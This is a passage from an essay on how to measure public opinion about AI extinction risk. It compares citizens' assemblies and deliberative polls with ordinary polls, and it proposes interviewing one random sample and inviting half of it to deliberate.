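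In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes something much bigger, a global consultation through AI chatbots followed by online deliberation and citizens' assemblies. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace, Landemore and the Taiwanese official Audrey Tang proposed a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*.

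These proposals are mainly about what people want from AI and who should govern it. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk is acceptable, but not to diagnosing technical incidents. By the same reasoning, an assembly would be better at judging whether a 2% chance of extinction is tolerable than at estimating the chance. But a poll about belief would have to ask ordinary people, and they can judge how convincing they find the experts on each side.

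### What people think now and what they would think

Luskin and colleagues say that an ordinary poll shows what the public thinks, while a deliberative poll shows what it would think with more time and information. Either could count as a measure of the public's considered view.

The case for measuring informed opinion is strongest when people have hardly thought about a subject. If most answers about AI extinction risk are guesses, a government learns little from counting them, and may learn more from 300 people who spent a weekend on the question. But those 300 are no longer typical of the public. Voters who never attended will choose the next government, and they may reject a policy the participants came to support.

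Informed opinion also depends on the information people have, and information about AI changes fast. Hewitt and colleagues warn that deliberative polls on AI may soon be out of date. Someone who studied AI extinction risk carefully in 2023 would have known nothing about the systems of 2026. Because experts disagree so much, there may also be no single answer that an informed public would reach.

The term "considered view" is therefore clearer when used for opinions that people already hold. A considered view doesn't have to be well informed, since someone can think about AI extinction for years and still be wrong about how AI works. Moore uses "potential opinion" for what people say after a briefing, and a pollster should report it as a conditional, as in "after hearing these arguments, 40% thought extinction likely".

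Whether current or considered opinion matters more depends on the claim. A senator who says voters are demanding action needs evidence of what they think now. Someone who argues that ordinary people find the danger plausible could learn more from people who have heard the best arguments on both sides, provided the result doesn't depend on who wrote the briefing. A pollster could measure both by interviewing one large random sample and inviting a random half of it to deliberate. The pollster would then re-interview everyone, including those who declined, to see how far learning and discussion had moved opinion.
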